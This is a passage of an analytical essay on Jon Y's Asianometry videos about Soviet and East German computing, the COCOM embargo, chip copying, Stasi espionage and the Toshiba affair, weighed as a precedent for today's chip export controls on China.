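# Jon Y (Asianometry) on Soviet Computers, Chips and the COCOM Embargo as a Precedent for Controls on China

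## Jon Y's Cold War videos and the embargo they describe

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies maintained a joint embargo on technology for communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. Western governments used it to agree on which technologies, including computers and chips, none of them would sell to the Soviet Union and its partners. American controls on AI chips for China have since revived the question of whether a group of countries can hold back a rival's computing by refusing to sell to it.

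In 1986 the Soviet Union had slightly more than 10,000 computers and the United States had 1.3 million, according to *Why the Soviet Computer Failed* (2022), a video essay by Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel and newsletter Asianometry. The gap is consistent with the embargo having worked, but it could have had other causes, and people who have studied the embargo disagree about its effect. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but they then spend much of their essay on how badly governments enforced it. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1979, while the embargo was still running, that export controls did not significantly hamper communist states. Kline and Hwang report that conclusion in their literature review in *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (2021). Their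 own view is somewhere between the two, that controls delay a determined rival but don't stop it.

Jon Y grew up in Southern California, the son of an analog chip designer, and went to college at Berkeley. He told the physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts the podcast Manifold, that he then spent about three years in Silicon Valley finance, writing research and valuation reports. After that he worked in coding, data and marketing at a series of start-ups, and the last one, a bra company, burned him out. He applied for jobs in Singapore, Shanghai, Taipei and Hong Kong, and took the best offer, which came from Taipei. He says in Stratechery's *An Interview with Jon Yu About YouTube and Making Semiconductors* (2025) that the channel began in 2017 as travel clips for his mother, who wanted to know what he was doing there. For about three years hardly anyone watched. By October 2024, he told the podcaster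 Dwarkesh Patel, he was making two videos a week and writing both at the same time. He starts from the history of a technology. In ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, he describes reading an article or blog post first, then scientific papers, then full textbooks, using Google Translate for Japanese material. In January 2025, when Stratechery added his scripts to its subscription bundle, the channel had more than 768,000 subscribers.

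Jon Y works as a well-read generalist, and like other generalists he can get details wrong. Viewers of the Soviet computer video pointed out that a newspaper he had presented as Pravda was really Pionerskaya Pravda, a paper for young readers. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, but it is a reason to check his figures and causal claims against other accounts.

Five of his videos bear on the embargo:

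- *Why the Soviet Computer Failed*, published on 7 July 2022, follows Soviet computing from the first machines of the Stalin years to the 1980s, including the decision to copy IBM.
- Another 2022 video deals with Russia's chip makers.
- *How Semiconductors Ruined East Germany*, from 2023, is about that country's expensive attempt to build a chip industry of its own.
- *Toshiba’s Big Technology Export Scandal* covers the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, in which a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviets forbidden machine-tool equipment. The written version calls Peter Wennink, head of the Dutch lithography company ASML, "now retiring", which puts the text shortly before he stepped down in April 2024.
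- *The Unlikely Rise and Collapse of the Bulgarian Computer*, out by November 2023, tells how Bulgaria became the Soviet bloc's big computer exporter and then lost the industry.

In Asianometry's *Looking Back at 2023* (2023), Jon Y noticed how much he had covered the Soviet Union but was not sure why. "I don't know if it is because of current events", he wrote, or whether the Soviet topics were simply more intriguing than the rest. His conversation with Hsu gives a better clue. He had been thinking about a video on the old American debate over cutting the Soviets off, because he heard the same debate going on about China. One side had feared that a ban would push Moscow into building its own industry. The other was willing to bet that the Soviets would never catch up. He said it is easy to call the bet correct in hindsight, but at the time it was "a very tough balance", and he would not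 say which policy was right for China.

### How COCOM worked

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The United States, Britain and France held confidential talks that year on a shared embargo, which led to a committee, COCOM, that began work early in 1950. COCOM operated secretively under a gentlemen's agreement, without a treaty. In its last years it had seventeen members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

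The scholar Førland argued in 1991, in work that Kline and Hwang summarise, that COCOM was a tool of economic warfare, though it is often classed as a sanction. A sanction puts pressure on a government to change its behaviour, whereas COCOM's members wanted to impede Soviet military power whatever Moscow did. So it makes little sense to judge the embargo by whether Soviet policy softened. It is fairer to judge it by how many years it added to the technology gap (the time between a product's appearance in the leading country and its equivalent elsewhere), and by the lost sales and quarrels that the delay caused for the West.

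The members kept three lists: one for nuclear equipment, one for weapons, and an industrial list for dual-use technology, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The industrial list included computers and semiconductors. It was the hardest to draw up, because the same computer can plan a factory's deliveries or calculate the path of a missile, and the shipping papers don't show how the buyer will use it. The members had to revise the lists every few years because an advanced machine becomes an ordinary one within a decade. Galeev and Sastry note that in the early years the embargo even covered typewriters.

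Decisions required unanimous consent, so when a government asked for an exception to let one of its firms sell a listed item, any other government could block the request. These requests were common enough that by 1970 the CIA was compiling statistics on them and the money at stake.

Each member government carried out COCOM's decisions through its own export laws and licences, and decided for itself whether to prosecute smugglers. COCOM had a staff of fourteen in the 1980s, with no real power to inspect and none to punish. Of the seventeen members, only the United States controlled re-exports, the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another. A machine legally exported to a friendly country could therefore be resold to Moscow without breaking that country's rules. Western companies were also strongly tempted to sell to the Eastern bloc because it was a large and growing market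 they did not want to lose.

The Battle Act of 1951 gave Washington some leverage, because allies could lose American aid if they traded with the communist countries. But in the 1960s and 1970s, as relations with Moscow thawed and the European and Japanese economies grew, the allies pressed harder for looser rules.

In the late 1960s, Soviet ministries decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964 that set the standard for the whole industry. The US government forbade IBM to export it to them. According to the script of Jon Y's *Why the Soviet Computer Failed*, which the blogger vak (2024) reposted in full, the Soviets lacked adequate documentation and had to get genuine machines through spies or middlemen. They still obtained the System/360, but the ban cut their engineers off from the people who had built it and could have explained it.

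That ban was an American decision, and American rules were often stricter than COCOM's. This annoyed the allies, who also suspected the Americans of bending the rules for their own firms. In 1978 Jimmy Carter's administration refused to let the American manufacturer Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, but later reversed the decision. Other COCOM members, which the United States had discouraged from making similar deals, wondered whether the real aim had been to save the business for an American company.

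COCOM lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Its members cut the lists after the Berlin Wall fell and dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994. Many of the restrictions stayed in national law until 1996, when the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced them. Under that looser agreement, governments share information about sensitive exports, and no member can veto another's sale.

### Why owning a chip does not teach a factory to make it

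A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that holds many transistors and the connections between them. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. With separate transistors, a manufacturer has to make each one and wire them together, while a chip factory makes them all together. In Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Jon Y compares the process to a printing press that prints a hundred chips in one pass.

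The printing goes roughly like this. A supplier melts very pure silicon, draws a large single crystal out of the melt and slices it into discs called wafers. The factory lays a thin film of material on a wafer and covers it with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light. In the next step, lithography, a machine shines light onto the wafer in the pattern of the circuit. Chemicals then etch that pattern into the film below. The factory lays down another film and repeats the process for the next layer. Jon Y told Hsu that a current three-nanometre process has about 80 patterned layers with 15 to 20 steps each, or well over a thousand steps in total. Soviet-era chips took far fewer steps but posed the same problem.

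The problem is yield, the share of chips made that work. Suppose a chip takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure anywhere ruins the chip. The yield is then *pⁿ*. With 100 steps at 99 percent each, about 37 chips in 100 work. At 95 percent each, fewer than one in 100 works. Real defects don't fall so evenly, but one factory can still turn out sixty times as many good chips as another with the same drawings and machines, because its people are slightly better at every step.

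Jon Y illustrated this point to Patel by saying that a thousand steps, each done right 98 or 99 percent of the time, would give a yield of 40 percent. His arithmetic is wrong, but the correct figures make his case stronger. At 99 percent per step, only about four chips in 100,000 would work after a thousand steps. A 40 percent yield would require getting each step right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

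An engineer in Moscow or East Berlin with a Western chip could reverse engineer it, which means taking it apart to work out how to copy it. This was slow but possible. The engineer could open the casing, strip the layers off one at a time, photograph each under a microscope and redraw the circuit. The photographs would reveal the design, but not how hot the furnace was, how pure the gases were, or what the original factory had changed when half its wafers failed.

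Jon Y likes to explain this in terms of cooking. In Asian Century Stocks' *10 Questions with Jon Y at Asianometry*, he says lithography machines are "like ovens for a kitchen", and that the recipe and the cooks set one factory apart from another. Much of the recipe isn't written down. He told Patel that chip-making skills pass from master to apprentice, with one person who knows only etching training the next. Twenty years of someone's practice is much harder for a spy to steal than a document or a machine.

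A country that copies also starts late, because it can't take a product apart until the product is released. By the time the copy works, the original manufacturer has usually moved on to something newer. Copying can shorten the gap, sometimes by a lot, but a country that only copies stays behind. Jon Y makes the same point about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that now leads the industry. TSMC began with an older process acquired from abroad, and he thinks it would not have succeeded if it hadn't improved that process itself.

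People who train abroad can bring know-how home. According to the Computer History Museum's *Cold War Computing*, hundreds of Bulgarian engineers trained in Japan, then a COCOM member, between 1965 and 1969 so that they could build a line of computers in Bulgaria. Assembling computers is easier than making chips, but the engineers still returned with know-how that they couldn't have gotten from smuggled machines.

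In 1976 a Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy advised the government to shorten COCOM's lists of products and concentrate on "design and manufacturing know-how", which it called "absolutely vital" to America's technological lead. On that view, selling Moscow a finished computer matters less than signing a contract to build a computer factory and train its staff.

Secrets flowed into East Germany and the Soviet Union, but Jon Y told Patel that the Soviets "could never mass produce it". That failure alone doesn't show how much credit the embargo deserves, because an economy in which hardly any factory manager wanted a computer would produce the same result as an embargo on equipment. Factories improve their yield by running a lot of wafers and studying what went wrong, so a factory with few customers learns slowly even if it can buy any machine it likes.

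## How the Soviet Union came to copy IBM, 1948 to 1989

Jon Y's own explanation in *Why the Soviet Computer Failed* also centres on a lack of customers. He first discusses the earliest Soviet machines, which were good enough to rule out the simplest explanation, that Soviet engineers weren't capable enough.

### Fast machines in small numbers

News of ENIAC, an electronic computer Americans had finished two years before, reached the Soviet Union in 1948. According to the script that vak reposted, many people there dismissed it as propaganda. But the country needed faster arithmetic. The nuclear weapons programme alone had more than a hundred young women calculating for eight hours a day. The Academy of Sciences founded a computing institute, ITMVT, that same year. Its director, General Nikolai Bruevich, was convinced that reliable electronic computers were impossible in the near future, and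 had the staff work on mechanical ones.

Sergei Lebedev, the head of an electrotechnical institute in Kyiv, built an electronic computer anyway. His MESM (Jon Y translates the name as "little calculating machine") had about 6,000 vacuum tubes and took up 60 square metres. In December 1951 it worked out 585 values for an artillery table, doing 250,000 calculations in two and a half hours, or about 28 per second. Scientists at ITMVT who disagreed with Bruevich went to Nikita Khrushchev, who had seen MESM and liked it. He let them depose the general and start on a much bigger electronic machine, BESM-1.

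BESM-1 could do 8,000 to 10,000 operations per second, while the American UNIVAC I of 1951 did about 1,000. An institute called SKB-245 was building a domestic rival, STRELA, which did 2,000, and STRELA's supporters argued that nobody needed more. Jon Y finds this argument bizarre and compares it to the present-day view that "28 nanometer chips are just fine".

Near the end of the work, the BESM-1 team needed cathode ray tubes for the memory. The only ministry that made them was the one SKB-245 belonged to, and it refused to supply any. The team used mercury tubes instead, which were worse, and in 1951 a state commission picked STRELA. Users soon found that STRELA kept breaking down and couldn't solve the equations needed for nuclear work. The head of the nuclear programme asked for BESMs as replacements, but by then it was 1955. Even so, BESM-1 remained the fastest computer in Europe for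 a few more years.

Jon Y thinks the Soviets' problem was that they built so few computers. He says of the output figures for 1959 and 1964, "This is where the battle was lost". Those figures are shown below with his totals for 1986 and a 1970 census from *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), an essay on the history of Soviet computing.

| | Soviet Union | United States | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
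| Computer output, 1959 | $59 million | $1 billion | 17 times |
| Semiconductor pieces made, 1964 | 200 million | 1.36 billion | 7 times |
| Computers in operation, January 1970 | 5,500 | 62,500 | 11 times |
| Computers, 1986 | about 10,000 | 1.3 million | 130 times |

Jon Y blames quotas. A Soviet steel plant had to make a set amount of steel, and its manager got no reward under the quota for improving quality or efficiency, so a computer that saved fuel or labour was of little use to him. In the West, automation of steelmaking and other industries created far more demand for computers than the military did. Soviet computer makers had no reason to train or support their customers, so ministers never saw what the machines could do and would not risk their own quotas to support the industry. In 1958 the computer plant at Penza, one of two in the country, asked for 50 computer experts and got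 7. Soviet industry was also slow to adopt a Soviet steel-casting method, even though thirty countries bought the rights to the patent.

In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary design of the later IBM-compatible family, also describes weak demand for computers. He recalls that in the mid-1960s people talked a lot about the usefulness of computers, but few customers, if any, could name a concrete problem that urgently needed one. This is good evidence because Levin made his career building the machines and had no motive to play down the need for them.

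Soviet engineers still produced good designs. The BESM-6, which went into production in 1967, did over a million operations per second, and the fastest American computers were only a little more than twice as fast. But Soviet factories built about 350 BESM-6s in twenty years, while IBM sold more than 12,000 of its 1401 model.

### The choice of the System/360

By the mid-1960s Soviet computers were also incompatible with each other. The BESM-6 handled data in six-bit units and the Minsk-32 in seven-bit units, and each plant's storage devices had their own standards. IBM had just solved this problem with the System/360, whose small and large models all ran the same programs. Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, who later became chief designer of the Soviet computers modeled on it, describes the Soviet response in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. In January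 1967 a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended that the new Soviet computers adopt the System/360's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. A government resolution that December launched the project, which became the Unified System, or ES, and the Soviet Union's allies soon joined it.

The main argument for copying IBM was that a Soviet machine with the same architecture could run existing Western software, and the Soviets had little of their own. Dorodnitsyn reported in 1969 that the Soviet stock of software was at about the level the Americans had reached in 1960. Soviet mathematicians had also found that System/360 programs used between a third and two-thirds as much memory as similar programs for the BESM-6.

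Opponents said that copying would make the country an intellectual colony of the West. They warned in one memo, which Jon Y quotes, that it would "bring the development of computer technology in our nation to an end". Lebedev had a more technical objection, which Levin describes in the second part of his essay. He thought that large and small computers would solve different kinds of problems, so nobody would need to move programs between them. He was wrong about this, and compatible software became its own industry.

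The Soviets could also have got compatibility through ICL, Britain's biggest computer maker. In 1968 ICL offered them the technology and documentation of its System 4, plus money and specialists for joint development. System 4 could run System/360 software, thanks to a licence from the American company RCA. Jon Y considers the offer promising, because the Soviets would have learned British programming methods and kept some industrial sovereignty. He says they refused because working with ICL would have delayed the project by at least a year and a half, when the party leadership wanted results. East Germany had also already started copying the IBM machine, and a change of course would have angered its government.

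In 1969 Boris Rameev, the deputy chief designer in charge of software, proposed switching to the ICL and Siemens designs, whose makers were willing to help. His opponents pointed to the work already done and to IBM's better software, which they expected to obtain despite the embargo. In December the minister chose IBM. Rameev and the deputy minister who had backed him left the project.

Levin thinks that later writers have exaggerated the importance of this quarrel. He says it involved a small circle of people, and the rival systems were so alike that the choice between them hardly mattered. The government had looked into buying European licences, but the foreign currency never arrived in time. In an earlier video listed on *The Asianometry Podcast* (2023), Jon Y describes how ICL failed to keep up with its American and East Asian competitors and eventually sold itself to Fujitsu. An alliance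 with ICL would have given Soviet engineers teachers they could talk to, which would have been valuable, but it probably wouldn't have kept them level with IBM.

The harm done by the American ban on System/360 exports is less clear. Przhijalkovskiy, like Jon Y, complains that the Soviets lacked documents and working machines. But Levin remembers that IBM's documentation was more complete than its European rivals' and that many ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. The two engineers may mean different documents. A programming manual describes what each instruction must do, but not how IBM built the circuits that do it. Levin also says that his colleagues had to hunt for missing documents. In 1970 his institute sent programmers to East Germany to use an IBM computer, and in 1971 it got its own second-hand System/360 running. So the ban delayed the Soviets and left them to work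 out much of the hardware themselves.

### How the gap narrowed and then widened

The 1967 resolution called for 28 new computer plants and 20,000 computers by 1975. According to Przhijalkovskiy's production table, Soviet and Bulgarian plants had made 1,025 ES machines by the end of that year. Output then rose to about a thousand a year. This was still far below IBM's output, but the ES was easily the most successful Soviet computer programme. Factories eventually built almost 17,000 ES machines, compared with about 3,900 of the Minsk series, the most common of the earlier computers.

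Part of the shortfall came from the programme's own rules. Military inspectors had the final say over every design, although the Ministry of Defence bought no more than a fifth of the computers. Przhijalkovskiy thought this arrangement made the computers heavier, slower to develop and notably more expensive.

Copying did bring the Soviets closer to the West. Jon Y cites CIA estimates that the technology gap shrank from 10–15 years in the mid-1960s to about 4–6 years in the 1970s. These estimates fit badly with his statement that the Soviets built their first- and second-generation computers only two or so years after the West. He is probably comparing different things. The Soviets took roughly two years after the West to get a new kind of machine working. The longer estimates appear in a passage about software, and they roughly match the lag in Dorodnitsyn's report.

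The gap widened again in the 1980s. Jon Y says that Western computers had become much harder to reverse engineer and that Soviet industry had lost the ability to develop anything new on its own. In *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science*, František Janouch retells a joke he heard in Moscow, in which Japanese experts who had thought the Soviets were 15 or 20 years behind now conclude that they are behind "forever".

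Przhijalkovskiy agrees that the gap grew, but blames a shortage of chips. By 1984 IBM and its Japanese competitors were building their large computers from chips that each held a big block of circuitry. His designers knew what they wanted to build, but Soviet factories didn't mass-produce such chips, and almost nothing came of a group of planned ES models. The first ES computer with experimental versions of these chips appeared in 1988, but the Penza plant declined to manufacture it for lack of money and equipment.

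Jon Y says that by 1989 a quarter of the Soviet Union's 13,613 general-purpose computers were ES-1022s, built in 1974 to a 1965 design. He dates them too early. Przhijalkovskiy's table lists only 100 ES-1022s made before 1976 and 3,300 made between 1976 and 1980, so the Soviets were still mass-producing a 1965 design more than a decade after it came out. The table also shows that Soviet and Bulgarian plants had made nearly 11,700 ES computers by 1985, so Jon Y's 1986 total of "slightly more than 10,000" looks like a count of mainframes. If the American figure includes smaller machines, the real ratio of American to Soviet computers was below 130 to 1.

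### Copying chips at Zelenograd

Jon Y says little in this video about how the Soviets made chips. In *Why Russia Lacks ‘Smart’ Weapons* (2022), the historian Chris Miller tells the best-known story about it. Boris Malin, an exchange student, came home from Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments chip in his luggage, and the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics ordered him to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations".

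The official allowed three months. CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* reports that Malin's department found redrawing the circuit easier than making the chip, which took more than 300 separate operations that the department had to master from scratch. A team of 250 people needed from 1962 to 1965 to start pilot production. The factory at Fryazino, near Moscow, only started real production in 1969, eight years after Texas Instruments announced the original chip in October 1961. The Soviets were evidently able to make a single working chip sooner than that, since according to Miller they made their first only four years after the Americans.

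The main centre of Soviet chip-making was Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow that Khrushchev approved in 1962. Its Angstrem plant modelled memory chips on Western ones, and for a time it did so quickly. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC’s in the USSR* dates the plant's 4-kilobit chip to 1975 and its 16-kilobit chip to 1978, each a year after Intel's. Angstrem based the 16-kilobit chip on one from the American company Mostek. It first used a package 10 millimetres wide, then narrowed it to 7.5 millimetres to get closer to Mostek's 7.62 (0.3 inches). In Soviet catalogues, though, "analogue" usually meant a similar part and seldom an exact copy.

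Malashevich and Malashevich, in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, go further and say that exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials and equipment differed from Western ones. They put Zelenograd's designs between zero and three years behind the world's best from 1964 to 1980. One of the two worked for Angstrem, so that estimate may be biased in Zelenograd's favor. They acknowledge, however, that production volume was far behind. The country couldn't afford enough mass-production factories, so the ministry assigned routine production to Zelenograd's experimental plants. This left those plants little capacity to try new processes, and from about 1980 the designs fell behind too. When Angstrem attempted a 256-kilobit chip in 1985, the yield was so low that by 1988 the plant had made only small experimental batches.

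### Imported technology as an addiction

Jon Y thinks importing technology can work, but he warns that a country may develop an "uncontrollable and irreversible addiction" to the imports if the technology fails to take hold and no innovation follows at home. Soviet rocketry is one of his examples of a successful transfer. The Soviets started with German scientists and war booty, and soon went beyond what they had taken. China did the same with German solar panel technology, and Japan, Taiwan and South Korea with early American semiconductors.

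He doesn't say what made the difference, but his argument about quotas suggests an answer. Chinese solar firms and East Asian chip makers sold to customers who could go elsewhere, so they had to keep improving what they had imported. Soviet rocket designers could sell only to the state, but the state cared very much whether the rockets flew. The typical buyer of an ES computer couldn't choose another supplier and had little reason to want a better machine.

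Copying chips is a hard way to catch up, even with eager customers. Kenneth Flamm (2024), an economist who reviewed Miller's book *Chip War*, notes that semiconductor firms also tried to let others pay for the research and then follow quickly, mostly with poor results. The cost of a chip falls as a maker's total output grows, so whoever starts first keeps an advantage.

The addiction argument is weakest where it claims that the Soviets lost the ability to design. In 1979 a Zelenograd institute produced a single-chip 16-bit computer with its own architecture, and a state commission found no foreign equivalent. Levin praises the PS-2000, a Soviet computer unrelated to IBM's architecture. Some of the talent evidently survived, and Przhijalkovskiy's account of the 1980s is mostly about chips his designers could not get. Jon Y concedes that the Soviets could never have written anything close to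 IBM's software. Without copying, they might have stayed more independent, but they would have had very little software to run.

### The embargo among other causes

Jon Y argues in the Asianometry video that the Soviet computer industry failed because "it could not produce enough good computers, fast enough", and he traces that to the quotas. A review on the blog Under Southern Eyes complains that the video never really answers the question in its title. The reviewer blames central planning, in which politicians made the decisions about computers and users had little say, but Jon Y says this too. The reviewer is partly right, because Jon Y gives two explanations, the production failure and the decision to copy IBM, and doesn't weigh them against each other. If the Soviets had already lost in production by 1964, the decision to copy IBM can't have caused that, though it may help explain why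 they never recovered.

He gives even less weight to ideology. Soviet journalists did attack computers. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) describes a scornful piece by the science editor Boris Agapov, written in May 1950 after *Time* put an American computer on its cover. But Lebedev was building MESM then and finished it the following year, so Jon Y is probably right that ideology mattered less than production.

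Miller's list of causes is similar but broader. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, he says that the United States had a vast civilian market, which paid for research, and supply chains that drew on cheap labour in Southeast Asia and expertise in Europe and Japan. The Soviets had neither, and the industry moved too fast for their copying to keep up. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for most of the industry's history. At that rate, a country that stays six years behind makes chips with about an eighth as many transistors as the leader's, however well it copies.

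The embargo plays a small part in Jon Y's explanation. He never mentions COCOM in the script, but he brings up the ban on System/360 exports and notes that dependence on Western technology hurt the Soviets whenever Western governments tightened their export rules in a crisis. According to Flamm, Miller also thinks people overstate the controls' effect. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on COCOM's lessons for policy on China, likewise concludes that the Soviets obtained key technologies and fell behind for other reasons.

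Yet the embargo is hard to separate from some of those other reasons. The Soviets lacked an international supply chain partly because COCOM's members wouldn't let them join theirs, a point Malashevich and Malashevich stress. Western and Japanese chip makers could buy materials and machines from each other, while Zelenograd had to develop nearly all of its own, with only a few smuggled samples to study. The effect was probably strongest in the 1980s, when the Soviets could easily get the plans of advanced chips but lacked the equipment to make them, and the West had tightened its controls. Flamm adds that in the CIA's estimate the Soviets imported enough equipment and materials for their military needs, at very high cost, and that civilian industry suffered most. If so, the embargo made Soviet weapons more expensive but did the most damage to civilian computers, the main subject of Jon Y's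 video.

At the end, Jon Y discusses the American hawks, who complained that the United States was selling the Soviets the means to catch up. "In some ways they were right", he says, since the Soviets couldn't have matched IBM's software on their own. But they remained behind even with all that they bought and copied. One can infer from his figures that Western technology saved the Soviets several years, and that a stricter embargo might have denied them some of that time. Jon Y calls the story "a lesson for all to study" but doesn't say what the lesson is for export controls.

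## Spying, smuggling and the Toshiba case in the Soviet bloc

The Soviets relied on Western technology before the embargo began. In the script of *Toshiba's Big Technology Export Scandal*, Jon Y says one can argue that the Soviet economy was stronger after the Second World War than before it, despite the destruction, because it had acquired so much foreign equipment. Before the war, trade with Europe equalled only 1 percent of Soviet national product. Then the country received more than a billion dollars' worth of modern American equipment under Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme, and confiscated German assets wholesale.

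COCOM blocked legal purchases of the most advanced goods, so the Soviets organised other ways to get them. Their agencies worked from "shopping lists" approved by the commission that ran Soviet military industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*. The KGB and the GRU (military intelligence) got about 70 percent of the most significant military-related items. Trade officials, scientists and spies from Soviet allies helped with the rest. East Germany was well placed for this work because its agents shared a language with West German engineers and salesmen.

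### An order to copy Texas Instruments

East Germany also wanted chips for itself. In *How Semiconductors Ruined East Germany*, Jon Y describes a buying trip to Britain in 1959. That year Erich Apel, a senior economic official, complained that bad administration had already set the country back at least three or four years in semiconductors. In *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR*, the historian Augustine (2003) writes about Werner Hartmann, the physicist who was supposed to make up the lost time. Hartmann opened a chip laboratory in Dresden in 1961, but it took him until 1966 to get the buildings and equipment to start developing chips.

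Hartmann didn't want to copy, and wrote in 1964 that copying would never let East German engineers really master the technology and would keep them years behind. He wanted more trade and more contact with foreign scientists, but got less of both. His superiors refused to let him visit the United States and Japan. He asked them to buy a complete design for a pilot production line, but the Soviets had none to sell and the Americans prohibited such exports. From mid-1966 he couldn't travel to the West because he had dealings with Soviet research institutes. Yet the Soviets shared little with him. Their minister gave him some instruments for measuring dust and answered his questions about yield, but could not let East German specialists attend Soviet conferences.

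On 29 June 1967 the East German electronics minister, Otfried Steger, pulled a cardboard box of Texas Instruments SN 74 series chips out of his briefcase and told Hartmann's laboratory to copy them. A Soviet team was working separately on the same chips. The next day Steger classified all the laboratory's work and told its staff to keep silent at the meetings they still had to attend with other semiconductor plants. Workers from the factory that was going to mass-produce the chips had trouble getting into the laboratory to see how the processes worked.

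The laboratory still finished its first copy in March 1968, and Augustine rates the performance of the early copies as very good. In November 1973 it completed a laboratory version of a Texas Instruments calculator chip with about 4,000 transistors. But in 1982 Hartmann complained that pocket calculators were still rare in East Germany, while every West German household had one or two.

Hartmann also received photocopied production instructions, evidently from American companies. He thought they were useless because most of the material had already appeared in American journals, and the rest called for American materials he couldn't get. Only he and the relevant department heads were allowed to read the papers, and the department heads could not discuss them with each other or with their staff. He thought the government would have done much better to spend the money on sending a few specialists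 abroad.

Jon Y says that at some point in the 1970s, people could no longer tell from a chip's form how it had been made. The change was probably gradual, since Hartmann's people could still copy the calculator chip in 1973. Once it had happened, a sample was much less useful to anyone trying to copy the chip.

### What the Stasi bought

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and spy agency. About 40 percent of its foreign branch's sources in West German companies, research institutes and universities were stealing scientific and technical secrets, according to Physics Today's *The Stasi spies in science*. One of the best was Hans Rehder, a physicist at the West German electronics companies Telefunken and AEG. In *Seduced by Secrets*, the historian Macrakis reconstructs his career from his file. Rehder was in debt when the Stasi found him. By 1961 he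 had delivered documents worth an estimated 4 to 5 million West German marks, for a salary of 400 marks a month and several hundred more per delivery. He spied for twenty-eight years and was never caught.

Equipment was harder to get than documents, and the Stasi relied on traders such as Gerhardt Ronneberger to obtain it. He was an electrical engineer who ran foreign trade for East Germany's electronics industry and had worked for the Stasi since 1965. His memoir, *Deckname »Saale«* (Ronneberger, 1999), describes a trip to Bavaria in 1982 to buy embargoed Japanese machines for making transistors. The seller was a small trading firm that depended on such deals to stay in business. West German authorities arrested Ronneberger on that trip, but he went back to work after his release.

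In *Out of Sight*, the historian Zatlin (2008) describes Ronneberger's methods from the Stasi's files. Ronneberger got a computer-aided design machine across the border by listing it under a false name in the middle of a very long bill of lading. An Austrian businessman left components in a locker at a West Berlin railway station and brought him the key. When the Soviets wanted an American laser-guided landing system, Ronneberger had a West German buy a plane fitted with one and fly it to East Germany. Soviet specialists removed the system, and the plane went back to West Germany for resale. Other operations went less smoothly, as in 1984, when a camper van full of smuggled silicon caught fire outside a hotel in Erfurt and nearly half the load burned.

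The embargo raised prices, and Zatlin reports that Ronneberger paid 30 to 80 percent above the going rate for embargoed goods. But some of his buying had little to do with the embargo. In 1985 he negotiated for 50,000 memory chips from a South Korean company, which wanted about half what the East German factories charged and offered to print an East German manufacturer's name on them. His colleague blurted out that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo".

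Macrakis thinks the Stasi was good at collecting secrets, but that its espionage "faltered" when the economy had to use them. In her essay *Science and the Stasi* (2009), she adds that each smuggled document deepened the dependence on spying and weakened the drive to innovate, much like the addiction Jon Y describes in Soviet computing. But she doesn't think theft always fails, and writes that Japan was far better than East Germany at turning secrets into products.

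### Toshiba's memory chip

Ronneberger's biggest deal came closer to providing East Germany with real training. In 1985 he persuaded Toshiba to supply, for 25 million West German marks, the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit memory chips, the most advanced of the time. East Germany was still struggling with 64-kilobit chips. Toshiba was secretly breaking the COCOM rules, but Zatlin says it delivered products, know-how and customer service "with remarkable zeal".

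Zatlin and Jon Y both sometimes confuse bits with bytes. Zatlin once writes "256-kilobyte" for a 256-kilobit chip, and a viewer's forum post, *How Semiconductors Bankrupted East Germany*, points out the same confusion in Jon Y's video. A byte is eight bits, so the mistake makes a chip's capacity sound eight times larger than it was. The later "one-megabit" chip stored a little over a million bits, as the catalogue entry in Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* confirms.

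The deal fell apart in 1987, when the Americans exposed Toshiba's sale of machine tools to the Soviet Union. Toshiba feared being caught again and offered to refund 95 percent of the money if the East Germans destroyed all the evidence, including the chip designs. Ronneberger kept the original templates and made copies, which he broke and put in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched.

On those terms East Germany got the designs for only 1.25 million marks, but it lost Toshiba's help. Its engineers still had to set up dust-free production rooms, and the planned economy's usual bottlenecks delayed them. Each 256-kilobit chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, and the state sold them to its own factories for 17. Similar chips cost 18 to 54 East German marks in Western Europe, at the official exchange rate that Zatlin uses. An 80 percent smuggling premium would have raised the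 price of the most expensive of these to about 97 marks. The government might still have preferred to make its own chips, because it was short of Western currency and its smugglers could be arrested at any time.

Jon Y puts East Germany's spending on microelectronics at 14 billion marks from 1986 to 1990. Zatlin also gives the figure as 14 billion, but in West German marks and for the whole effort. At Zatlin's exchange rate, that is about 50 billion East German marks, so one of the two has probably mixed up the currencies.

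### How many chips came out of Dresden?

On 11 February 1986 the East German Politburo decided to develop a one-megabit chip, and on 12 September 1988 the engineers presented it to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. The journalist Park (2019), in *Made in GDR*, denies the rumour that the design was Japanese. The Stasi had stolen designs from Siemens, which had licensed its own from Toshiba, but the engineers found that these didn't fit East German machinery and drew up new ones. They still couldn't have made the chip without Western computers, equipment and ceramic casings, which were smuggled in through third countries such as India and Vietnam.

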